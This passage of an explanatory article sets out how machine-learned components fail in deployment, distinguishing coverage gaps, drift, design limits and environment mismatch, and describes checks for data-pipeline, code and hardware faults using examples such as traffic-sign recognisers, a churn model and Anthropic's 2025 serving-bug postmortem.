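# How machine-learned components fail in deployment: coverage gaps, drift, design limits and environment mismatch

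## What counts as a fault when behaviour is learned from data

A data-driven component is a part of a system whose behaviour is learned from sample data by an algorithm rather than written by a programmer. Examples include a credit-scoring model, the pedestrian detector in a car and the language model at the centre of a software agent. Such a component can fail in use, producing wrong output even though the code runs as intended and the hardware works.

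A failure like that can have four kinds of cause. The training data may have left out conditions that the component was bound to meet (a coverage gap). The world may have changed since the developers collected the data (drift). Something in the model's inputs, structure, objective or training procedure may keep it from doing the task however much data it gets (a design limit). Or the sensors, people and other systems around the component may differ from what its developers assumed (an environment mismatch). Each cause needs a different repair. If a road sign is missing from the training data, adding photographs of it will teach a recogniser that sign, but they will do little for a recogniser whose camera points away from the road.

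### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguished faults, errors and failures long before machine learning became common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave these terms the definitions that much of safety analysis still builds on. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

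A traffic-sign recogniser receives pictures from a car's camera and outputs which sign, if any, is in view. Suppose the car passes a 30 sign, the recogniser outputs "80", and the car drives through a village at 80. The excessive speed is the failure, the label "80" in the car's memory is the error, and the fault is whatever made the recogniser produce that label. If we draw the boundary around the recogniser alone, the wrong label is already a failure. It is also a fault in the car, because Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of a component as a fault in the system that contains it.

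A fault can lie dormant until some input, called the activation pattern, makes it produce an error. Most internal faults alternate between dormant and active states. An error can also disappear without causing harm. For example, a map may override a wrong speed limit, or the next camera frame may overwrite it before the car reacts.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, and a written specification is only a description of that purpose. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, in which case the fault was in the specification. They accept that, as a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only after seeing the damage.

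Not everyone uses these words the same way. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software-engineering standard in which an error may be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. This nearly reverses the first two links, so a reader of incident reports has to check which usage the writer intended.

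### Where learned behaviour strains the chain

In an ordinary program, an investigator finds a fault by comparing the code with the specification. For example, line 212 might have "greater than" where the specification has "at least". With a trained model, both the implementation and the specification are harder to use for this comparison.

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, points out that developers can specify the expected behaviour of a data-driven component only in part. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes training data as taking the place of a detailed specification. His example is the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", which leaves most of the behaviour undefined until somebody decides what makes a shape a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much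 cover the model must find one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Where nobody has decided, the behaviour depends by default on which images are in the training data. There is also no single faulty line of code to find, because the behaviour is encoded in numerical parameters that an algorithm adjusted together, in an arrangement that, as Kläs notes, rarely follows human intuition.

*On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) concludes from this that machine-learning systems are "inherently faulty not by design, but by paradigm", because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time will be wrong in the remaining cases even if its software has no design flaw. This view has some merit, but it risks making the word "fault" useless. If every misclassification reveals a fault, every model is faulty, and calling a model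 faulty doesn't help an engineer find the cause of a particular failure.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a trained model, like other software, fails systematically: the same input in the same state gives the same output. (Myllyaho and colleagues call such models non-deterministic, which does describe a language model that samples its words.) Which inputs arrive in operation is a matter of chance, so it makes sense to estimate how often they will activate the remaining faults and to set a limit on that rate. In their example, a recogniser may miss a stop sign without warning in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases, and the developers want 99.99 per cent confidence in that claim. On 100,000 representative test pictures of stop signs, they need fewer than 149 misses. This is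 below the 200 expected at a rate of exactly 0.2 per cent because they need a margin to reach that level of confidence.

"The component failed" can mean that a single wrong output had consequences or that the rate of wrong outputs exceeded the agreed limit. An engineer has to know which of the two somebody has reported. If a missed stop sign causes a crash, the car's service has failed even if the recogniser has stayed within its limit all year.

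### Functional insufficiency and triggering condition

The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including broken hardware and systematic faults such as software bugs. A braking system can have none of these faults and still not recognise a pedestrian. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), usually known as SOTIF, covers such cases. It deals with hazards that come from functional insufficiencies, which are roughly shortfalls in what a component can do even when it runs exactly as built. The insufficiency may be in the specification or in the performance of some element.

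An insufficiency does no harm until a condition in the outside world exposes it. ISO calls this a triggering condition, which *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) quotes as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This insufficiency makes no difference on a straight road. The triggering condition is a slower car ahead in the lane on a curved road, where the system brakes too late and hits it.

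This closely resembles a dormant fault and its activation pattern. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) acknowledges that a reader could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but notes that the measures against them are different. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the drawback of this separation is that engineers must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. For someone looking for causes, the broad definition from Avižienis and colleagues is enough, and under it an insufficiency is a fault because it is the judged cause of an error.

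The two standards also don't cleanly separate broken equipment from insufficient equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of outward-looking sensors between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and finds some that are hard to classify. A sensor that loses its calibration with age may fall under either standard. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both, because it involves both hardware and weather.

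The ISO terms do also help by making an analyst break a scenario into parts. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) does this for a car passing a row of parked vehicles. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians it cannot see. This stems from a gap in the specification, which omits hidden areas where pedestrians might stand. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. If machine-learned models do the perceiving and deciding, the specification gap becomes a data gap, and the training set must contain labelled hidden areas to close it.

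### Burton's causal model and the operational design domain

Burton combines the two vocabularies in one chain of five links. A cause, such as an unbalanced training set, leaves the model with an insufficiency, such as poor generalisation to rare signs. When the input contains a triggering condition, the insufficiency leads the model to output an error. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with a second sensor, may still catch the error. If it does not, and the error can lead to an unsafe action, the system has a safety-related failure.

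Diagnosis depends on the link from cause to insufficiency. In Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, "lack of generalization" has more than one cause. For under-specification, he lists a balanced training set as the remedy. For distributional shift, he lists no design-time remedy, only a check during operation that flags inputs unlike the training data. An engineer who has established that a model generalises badly therefore still needs to identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

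Burton also gives a formal statement of what the component owes to the system around it, which he calls a safety contract:

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all inputs, and $M_S(i)$ is the output of the machine-learning system (the model and its post-processing) for input $i$. $A$ stands for the assumptions about the operating domain and the technical set-up, and $G$ for the guarantees that the output must meet whenever those assumptions hold. For the sign recogniser, $A$ might require a calibrated camera at windscreen height on a public road in Germany, and $G$ might require the right label for every speed-limit sign within 50 metres.

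Nobody can prove this for every possible picture, so Burton replaces "every" with a probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \ge AC$$

$P_{ODD}(i)$ is the probability of meeting input $i$ in operation, and $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest share of satisfactory outputs that the developers will tolerate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70 per cent of the pictures come from clear days, 25 per cent from rain and 5 per cent from snow, and that the recogniser meets its guarantees for 99.9, 99 and 90 per cent of them respectively. The overall share is 0.6993 + 0.2475 + 0.045, or about 99.2 per cent, which meets a criterion of 99 per cent. If snow rises to 20 per cent and clear days fall to 55 per cent, the share drops to about 97.7 per cent. The recogniser no longer meets the criterion, although its performance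 in each kind of weather has not changed. Burton cautions that nobody can characterise $P_{ODD}$ perfectly for something as complex as driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

The subscript stands for operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the developers intend a system to work. The idea comes from automated driving, and Khlaaf proposes it for AI systems in general. Kläs uses a closely related idea, the application scope, which he limits by time, place and subject matter. One possible scope for a sign recogniser is all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as perceived by passenger cars in 2016, which excludes invalid signs and other countries, vehicles and years.

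The contract places no condition on outputs outside the domain. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume that every out-of-scope use fails, since developers cannot test representatively for an unlimited range of conditions. In their stop-sign example, they put the share of such use at 0.05 per cent, for reasons such as a car leaving German roads for France or a sign being redesigned. This lowers the tolerable failure rate inside the domain by a quarter, from 0.2 to about 0.15 per cent.

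A missing domain statement is worse for the investigator than a narrow one. Khlaaf argued that developers of general-purpose models had defined no operating envelope, and that this made the models' risks intractable to evaluate. It also makes failures intractable to diagnose, because an investigator can't establish whether an agent's training data should have covered the case where it failed if nobody has written down where the agent was supposed to work.

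### Three ways for a distribution to shift

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ the correct output for it. Developers train on examples from a distribution $P_{train}(x,y)$, and in use the component meets pairs from $P_{dep}(x,y)$. Any such distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The mix of inputs changes without changing the correct answer for any of them. The snowy winter above is an example, as is a taxi fleet that starts driving at night.

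Label shift is a change in $P(y)$ while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Some outcomes become more or less frequent, but each looks the same as before. For example, summer roadworks make temporary 60 signs far more common without changing how the signs look.

Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same picture now has a different correct answer. Kläs considers it unavoidable in the long term wherever the relation between $x$ and $y$ depends on more than stable physical laws, because test data can come only from the past.

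These definitions can overlap. For example, a blur might make 60 and 80 signs indistinguishable and affect both equally often. While the two signs are equally common, a blurred picture shows a 60 with probability one half. If roadworks make 60 signs five times as common as 80 signs, the probability rises to five sixths. $P(y \mid x)$ has changed for that picture, although the signs look and mean the same as before, so this also meets the definition of concept drift. The useful convention is to call it label shift as long as $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Sharp pictures don't create this overlap, because their labels are certain however common each sign is.

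Real changes are also hard to classify. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or deprecated more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. He places them all under concept drift, but the notation distinguishes three cases. A deprecated sign that is still standing is concept drift in the strict sense, because the picture is unchanged and the correct output is now "no instruction". A new design for an old meaning changes $P(x \mid y)$. An entirely new sign introduces pictures and an output that had zero probability in the training data.

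None of the three definitions involves a date. $P_{train}$ and $P_{dep}$ can differ on the first day of deployment because the developers drew a poor sample, or three years later because the roads have changed. Both cases may show the same statistical pattern, so classifying them by cause requires knowing when the difference arose.

### Four categories and the questions that separate them

A coverage gap exists when conditions belonged to the operational design domain at training time but were missing from the training data, or too rare in it. Suppose the training data for a sign recogniser included no pictures of the warning sign for migrating toads, although the sign already stood beside German roads. The recogniser labels the sign as something else. The test is whether more data of the missing kind would cure the failure. Here, a modest collection of labelled toad signs should be enough.

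Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, after the developers collected the training data. For example, a recogniser trained on pictures from 2016 may misread the signs that Germany changed in 2017. The test for drift is whether the component would have worked when data collection ended. Launch day is a convenient substitute for that date if launch followed soon after. If the recogniser trained in 2016 was first sold in 2018, however, drift could already cause failures on launch day.

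A design limit is a failure that more representative data would not fix. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so that an object $w$ metres wide at a distance of $d$ metres appears about $2000\,w/d$ pixels wide. A sign 0.6 metres wide at 80 metres takes up 15 pixels. If the model's input layer accepts only a picture shrunk to a quarter of its width, the sign becomes less than 4 pixels wide and loses the strokes that distinguish a 30 from an 80. Training on a million more pictures of distant signs would not help, because shrinking them would remove the same detail. Kläs's account of the sources of error supports the distinction, since it holds that more training data can reduce a model's variance (its sensitivity to the particular sample), whereas bias calls for a more complex model and some error is irreducible. He treats low image resolution as a matter of data quality,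 one of many points on which classifications disagree, but in this example the model's design discards detail that the camera captured.

An environment mismatch arises when the sensors, people, other systems or feedback around the component differ from what its developers assumed. Suppose a delivery company fits the recogniser to its vans, with the camera higher up and tilted three degrees. At the same focal length, that tilt moves a distant sign near the middle of the picture by about 105 pixels, perhaps out of the region where the model learned to expect signs. In Burton's terms, $A$ is false for the vans. Developers make such assumptions explicitly. For example, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which analyses an emergency braking system, assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and stably mounted.

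To check for a mismatch, engineers feed the recorded input to the component on a test bench, outside the live system, and see whether it fails again. This works best when the trouble lies with people or with other machines. For example, ISO's 2021 draft describes a driver who believes a function is on when it is off. Every recorded picture may then pass on the bench, because the component was not at fault. The tilted camera takes more care, because the tilt is in the recording and the raw picture fails on the bench as it did on the road. The engineer has to restore the assumed view, either by correcting the angle in software or by filming the same signs from a properly mounted camera. If the failure then disappears, the mounting was responsible.

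| Category | Would the component have failed on launch day? | Would more data of this kind cure it? | Does the same recorded input fail on the test bench? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes, if the data postdate the change | Yes, judged by today's correct output |
| Design limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Environment mismatch | Only if the mismatch already existed | Perhaps, for the new setting | No, once the bench restores the assumed setting |

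All of this holds only if the input values reached the model intact. A data pipeline fault is a conventional defect in how software collects, joins, transforms or delivers those values. It can look like any of the problems in the table, so an engineer has to rule it out first.

### One failure, several categories

A single failure can belong to several categories. For example, a van with a tilted camera might misread a sign introduced last year, at a distance where the sign is 4 pixels wide. This failure involves drift, a design limit and an environment mismatch, and repairing only one of them may not prevent it. Avižienis and colleagues regard this as normal, noting that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults.

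A single cause can fit two definitions. If a garage replaces a windscreen and puts the camera back crooked, the set-up no longer matches the developers' assumptions, which is an environment mismatch. The inputs have also changed since training, which is covariate shift, a form of drift. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful because it makes clear that the camera needs realigning.

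In other cases the category depends on what the documented operational design domain covers. For example, the recogniser might misread a French sign in France. If the domain was public streets in Germany, the failure is an environment mismatch, because the component is working in a setting its developers never assumed. If the domain included France from the beginning, the same error is a coverage gap, because the developers should have collected images of French signs.

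## Confirming the failure and ruling out the data pipeline

### Whether performance has fallen

The first sign of a failure is often a complaint or a drop in a dashboard metric. Either can be a false alarm, so an engineer should confirm that performance has fallen before looking for a cause.

Suppose a component was right in 92 per cent of cases on its reference data (labelled data from a period when the team knew how well it worked). It is now right in 90 per cent of 500 newly labelled cases. At the old rate we would expect 40 errors, and there are 50. If the true accuracy is still 92 per cent, an accuracy measured on 500 cases has a standard error of

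$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{500}} \approx 0.0121$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is therefore about 1.65 standard errors. A component that had not changed at all would make 50 or more errors in about 6 per cent of such samples, so a team that ran this check every week would see about three such results a year by chance.

This calculation treats the 92 per cent as exact. If it came from another sample of 500, it also has sampling error, and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. With 2,000 new labelled cases, the same gap would be 3.3 standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. The team needs about 1,500 new cases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 92 to 90 per cent at the customary 5 per cent significance level.

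The new cases also have to be comparable with the old ones. If all 500 came from customer complaints, a low score is not evidence of a general decline. The labels may also have been assigned too early. The Stanford course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) describe systems that count an advertisement as ignored if nobody clicks on it within a set time. Twitter's advertising team found in 2021 that most clicks came within five minutes but that some came hours later. If a team labels recent advertisements after five minutes and older ones after a day, its click predictor will seem to have started overestimating clicks, although only the labelling has changed.

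A single crash needs no such test, which is only for the claim that a component has become worse.

### When the labels come late

Often there are no new labels to count. Customers typically have one to three months to dispute a card payment, according to the same course notes, so a bank may wait three months to learn which payments its fraud model should have stopped. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a music-streaming service's model that predicts churn, meaning which customers will stop subscribing. The model scores subscriptions seven days before they expire, and a customer counts as lost after 30 days without renewal, so the correct answer arrives 37 days after the prediction.

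Some labels never arrive because the system's own actions prevent them. A service that recommends one film does not learn how the viewer would have responded to another. Practitioners described this problem in focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025). The seven groups included 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. The participants' teams kept statistics on their models' predictions in six of the groups and on the models' inputs in five, but they tracked outcomes such as sales in only four.

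Teams monitor inputs because they are available immediately. But a small change in an important input may do more harm than a large change in one that matters little to the model. Drift tests can show that inputs have changed, but not why.

### Two sources of the same change

Leest and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two events at the streaming service. In the first, users listen to less music. Their recorded activity falls, and more of them leave, because inactive users are more likely to leave. In the second, a table join fails. The join combines records from two tables by matching user identifiers, and the identifiers stop matching for some users. The software finds no listening events for these users and enters zero. Their recorded activity also falls, but they are listening as much as ever and are no more likely to leave.

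The first event may call for retraining or recalibrating the model, and the second for repairing the join. Retraining on the broken records would teach the model that zero activity is only a weak sign of leaving, which would be wrong once someone repaired the join.

An invented example with 10,000 users quantifies the difference between a behaviour change and a join failure. In the reference period, 1,000 users are inactive, of whom 40 per cent leave, and 9,000 are active, of whom 5 per cent leave. The model flags every user whose recorded activity is zero. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers it flags. The score is twice the number of correctly flagged users, divided by the number of flagged users plus the number of leavers. In the behaviour change, 2,000 active users become inactive. In the join failure, the pipeline records zero activity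 for 2,000 of the 9,000 active users.

| Situation | Users flagged | Leavers among them | All leavers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 1,000 | 400 | 850 | 0.43 |
| Behaviour change | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,550 | 0.53 |
| Join failure | 3,000 | 500 | 850 | 0.26 |
| Both | 4,556 | 1,278 | 1,550 | 0.42 |

On the day of the predictions, the team can see only the number of flagged users. That number is 3,000 after either event, even though the F1 score has risen in one case and fallen sharply in the other.

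Statisticians have methods for estimating performance without new labels, but each depends on an assumption about the source of the change. Importance weighting takes the labelled reference cases and gives more weight to those that have become more common. The weight of a case with recorded inputs $x^*$ is

$$w(x^*) = \frac{P_E(x^*)}{P_R(x^*)}$$

where $R$ is the reference batch and $E$ the new batch under evaluation. In the example, inactive users have gone from 10 to 30 per cent, so each one in the reference batch counts three times, and each active user counts seven ninths. The estimated F1 is 0.53. This is correct for the behaviour change, because the method assumes covariate shift and inactive users do still leave at a rate of 40 per cent. After the join failure the estimate is 0.27 too high. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been only 0.17 too high.

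Optimal transport makes the opposite assumption, that each case keeps its old label when its inputs change. It shifts the reference inputs to match the new ones with the least total movement. Here it turns 2,000 active users into inactive ones who still leave at a rate of 5 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.26. This estimate is correct if the join failed, but 0.27 too low if users' behaviour changed.

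Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with a churn model built from decision trees. They simulated the behaviour change by drawing more low-activity users into the sample, and the join failure by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the average error of each F1 estimate over 30 draws.

| Scenario | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
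|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred together, assuming no change gave the smallest error of the three. This may be because the two effects partly offset each other, as in the invented example, where the behaviour change raises F1 and the join failure lowers it, leaving the old figure of 0.43 close to the true 0.42. An engineer can't count on the effects cancelling out, and when they do, the stable score would hide a join that badly needs fixing.

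### Reproducing the changes on labelled data

The team can't identify the source from the inputs alone, but a record of what the pipeline did can help. If the software records whether the join succeeded for each user, the team can see that it failed for, say, 22 per cent of them. Leest and colleagues propose using such records to reproduce current conditions on the reference data, where the correct answers are available.

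It begins with the pipeline faults. If a join now fails for 22 per cent of users, the engineer deletes the joined fields for 22 per cent of the reference users and fills the holes as the live pipeline would. If the live system is using a week-old summary of listening activity, the engineer gives the reference users week-old summaries too. The study covers six kinds of fault:

- a missing field
- a failed join
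- a stale snapshot of the data
- a lag in processing recent events
- a changed mapping, such as the table that turns payment codes into payment types
- a new version of a whole group of calculations

Next, the engineer uses importance weighting to adjust for changes in the population, computing the weights only from variables the faults did not affect. If listening activity is unreliable but country and age are reliable, the engineer uses country and age. If a flag marks the affected rows and the fault affected users at random, the engineer can also compute weights from the unaffected rows. Finally, the engineer runs the model on the altered reference cases and scores its predictions against the known labels, applying the weights.

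This gives an estimate of current performance, written $V(G_E, M_E)$, where $G_E$ is the current population and $M_E$ the current state of the pipeline. Running the test again with one fault removed gives the repair gain, the improvement to expect from mending that fault:

$$\tau_j = V(G_E, M_E[j \leftarrow R]) - V(G_E, M_E)$$

The arrow means that part $j$ of the pipeline returns to its reference state while everything else stays as it is now. The effect of this change also depends on the population. In the invented example, fixing the join would raise F1 by 0.17 among the old users, but only by 0.11 (from 0.42 to 0.53) once many of them have become inactive.

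To test the method on cases with known answers, Leest and colleagues introduced faults into real datasets whose populations already differed. Twelve datasets came from TableShift, a public benchmark that divides each dataset by a variable such as region or source of hospital admission. They varied the mixture in five steps. In the first, the unfamiliar group made up 40 per cent of the reference batch and 60 per cent of the evaluation batch, and by the last, the two batches had nothing in common. Three more datasets were in time order and covered streaming subscriptions, New York taxi trip durations and loan defaults. They tried linear models, decision-tree models and small neural networks on every dataset.

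Reproducing both kinds of change usually gave the best estimate of current performance. With missing data on TableShift, this method's estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 4.8 for assuming no change and 12.2 for optimal transport. For loan defaults with missing data, however, its error was 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

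Including the population change in the test made the estimates of repair gain more accurate for every combination of dataset, fault and measure. For missing data in the churn model, the error in the estimated F1 gain fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points. On TableShift it fell only from 0.75 to 0.68, so most of the benefit there came from reproducing the fault.

The study also follows the churn model through twelve simulated weeks with five pipeline faults of varying size. In week 6, the largest gain, both estimated and measured, came from correcting a changed mapping of payment methods. Repairing the join that supplied users' profiles would have gained little, although it had failed for a substantial share of users and would be an obvious first suspect. In week 9, correcting the units of money was the most valuable repair, but its estimated effect was slightly harmful in a test that ignored the change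 in population. In week 12, refreshing the stale activity data would have lowered F1, because the model would have flagged fewer users wrongly but missed more of those who left.

The method missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the churn rate almost doubled from the week before. The drop also occurred without the injected faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Weighting can reproduce a change in the mix of users, but not a change in how similar users behave if the usable variables don't reflect that change.

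The experiments were also easier than a real incident. The researchers had injected the faults, and in the main experiments they gave the method a correct list of them. When they left some of four simultaneous faults off the list, the method's errors grew as more were omitted. They did not test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault. All the datasets were tabular, and the pipelines were short. Many teams may also lack the necessary records. In focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran the year before, participants from only two of seven sessions had a graph of how data flowed through their pipeline, and those from only one tracked how fresh their tables were. The experiments are good evidence that the size of a pipeline fault does not reliably indicate its harm, but they don't show that a team could find the faults.

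### Conventional defects that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that served the model.

The first, on 5 August, sent some short requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers set up for very long ones. It affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread the load made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. A user sent to the wrong server once was likely to stay on it, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

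The second bug was a faulty configuration on servers that used Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was an error in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for those chips. A new version of the code for choosing each next word exposed the error, and the system sometimes discarded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the error until engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

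Only the misrouting resembles a data pipeline fault, because it affected how inputs were delivered. The other two were ordinary defects in the software that produced the output. To users, all three looked like the model had become less capable. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the decline, according to the company, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

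Early in the incident, a bug misdirected 0.8 per cent of requests. Even if every one of those requests had failed, an accuracy of 92 per cent would have fallen by only about 0.7 points. A test would need about 5,400 cases for that gap to reach two standard errors. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had identified the causes, 38 days after the first bug appeared.

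*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines. It concluded that most did not centre on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being spread over many machines. The course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* report that 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as scheduling mistakes and incorrect joins. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), also from Google, cites the same study but classes 30 per cent of the failures as inherent to machine learning and 40 per cent as inherent to distributed systems. The count of 60 in 96 would leave 37.5 per cent for machine learning, so the two accounts probably define machine-learning failures differently.

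These counts cover outages in one pipeline at one company. An outage is more likely to have a conventional cause than a slow loss of accuracy is, so the proportion may not hold when the complaint is that a model has become worse. The only evidence on that complaint is expert judgement. Underwood (2021), drawing on more than ten years of running such systems at Google, says in *SRE for ML* that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, too few resources or serving configuration. The course notes similarly attribute a large share of apparent data shifts to internal errors, but give no figure.

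### The order of the checks

An engineer should check the code first, then the hardware, then the data pipeline and only then the model. The first three checks need no new labels, because the same input should give the same output as before.

To check the code, the engineer lists everything that changed shortly before the drop, including software releases, configuration, routing rules and the model version. The engineer then feeds stored inputs to the live version and compares its outputs with those recorded at release. For a language model that samples its words, the comparison should cover the probabilities the model assigns to them. The code that uses those probabilities to choose words, where Anthropic's compiler bug occurred, needs a separate test.

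Replaying old inputs can't expose an error that was already there at release, such as a defect in the training code. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, that corrupted the training updates while the usual measure of progress looked healthy. Bajaj reports that the mistake was discovered only when a contributor compared the code with the method's published specification. The engineer therefore also has to check the training code against the specification.

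To check the hardware, the engineer runs the same inputs on every type of machine that serves the component, under the same load and settings as in live use. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on, so a test on a lightly loaded machine might have passed. A camera or other sensor needs its own test, such as photographing a calibration chart.

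To check the pipeline, the engineer recalculates the inputs for a sample of recent cases from the original records and compares them with the values the model received. The age of each table and counts of rows, missing values and failed joins help locate a discrepancy. Automated checks can do much of this work. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* summarises a Google system that hundreds of product teams used to validate several petabytes of data a day. A check on the permitted range of values would miss a song count that a failed join had wrongly set to zero, because zero is a valid count. Detecting that error requires the record of the failed join.

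Finding a defect does not prove that it caused the drop, as the profile join in week 6 of the churn example shows. The engineer should rerun the recent cases with corrected inputs and count how many predictions change. If few do, the defect was probably not responsible, though it may still be worth fixing. If many do, the labels that arrive over the following weeks will show whether the new predictions are better. Any drop that remains once the code, hardware and inputs are sound must come from the model, its training data or the setting where it is used.

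## Checking whether the training data covered the failing conditions

Once the engineer has ruled out faults in the code, hardware and inputs, the training data are a good place to look next, because the team usually still has them and can count what they contain. The engineer checks whether the data included enough cases similar to the ones that fail. The answer depends on how the engineer defines "similar", and a low count does not by itself prove that the shortage caused the failure.

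### How gaps arise

Some gaps arise by chance. If one road scene in 10,000 contains a fallen tree, a random sample of 10,000 scenes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. It takes about 30,000 scenes to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and a sample of that size will contain only three such scenes on average.

A dataset can have many examples of each condition but very few of them combined. If rain, darkness and roadworks each occur independently in a tenth of scenes, only one scene in 1,000 shows roadworks on a rainy night.

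Groups of people can be underrepresented in the training data because they are a small part of the population or because the data source rarely reaches them. The way a team collects data can also exclude some conditions entirely. A test fleet that doesn't drive when it snows will never film snow, and a bank has no repayment data on the applicants it rejected. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't close these gaps.

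Other gaps exist because nobody decided what the data should contain. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who had worked on machine learning for critical systems, most of them at five companies in fields such as telecommunications and automated driving. Six said they lacked requirements for data variety or criteria for completeness. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and three described an unclear design domain. One interviewee's team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and the interviewee asked what that meant. The interviews show how a vague requirement can leave people to choose data out of habit, though ten interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

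Heyn and colleagues also list design domains that depend on the available data. Such domains can mislead an investigator, because a team that defines the domain as whatever its data contain will never find a coverage gap.

Developers can instead write down the expected mix of conditions before collecting any data. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, give an example in which 40 per cent of the test data are from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights, 20 per cent from rainy days and 10 per cent from rainy nights, with a required performance for each. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, suggests weather bureaus and vehicle sales statistics as sources for such figures. If the developers left no record of the expected mix, an investigator can use the same sources to reconstruct what it should have been when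 they collected the data.

### From a failing case to an experiment

Suppose the sign recogniser misreads a 30 sign on a rainy night. The engineer first describes the case by its attributes, such as the type of sign, light, weather, distance and camera. Several descriptions are worth trying, because the sign may also have been dirty or lit by oncoming headlights, and the rain may have had nothing to do with the mistake.

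The next step is to count the training cases that resemble the failures. In an invented example, 14,000 of 200,000 training pictures show rain and 30,000 show night, but only 40 show a speed-limit sign on a rainy night. Such counts require labels for weather and light, which many datasets lack. *VibE* (2025) reports from interviews that machine-learning engineers select samples with the suspected characteristics before asking for more data, and that one engineer spent a lot of time picking out such images by hand. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes that developers often don't know which attribute is causing poor performance.

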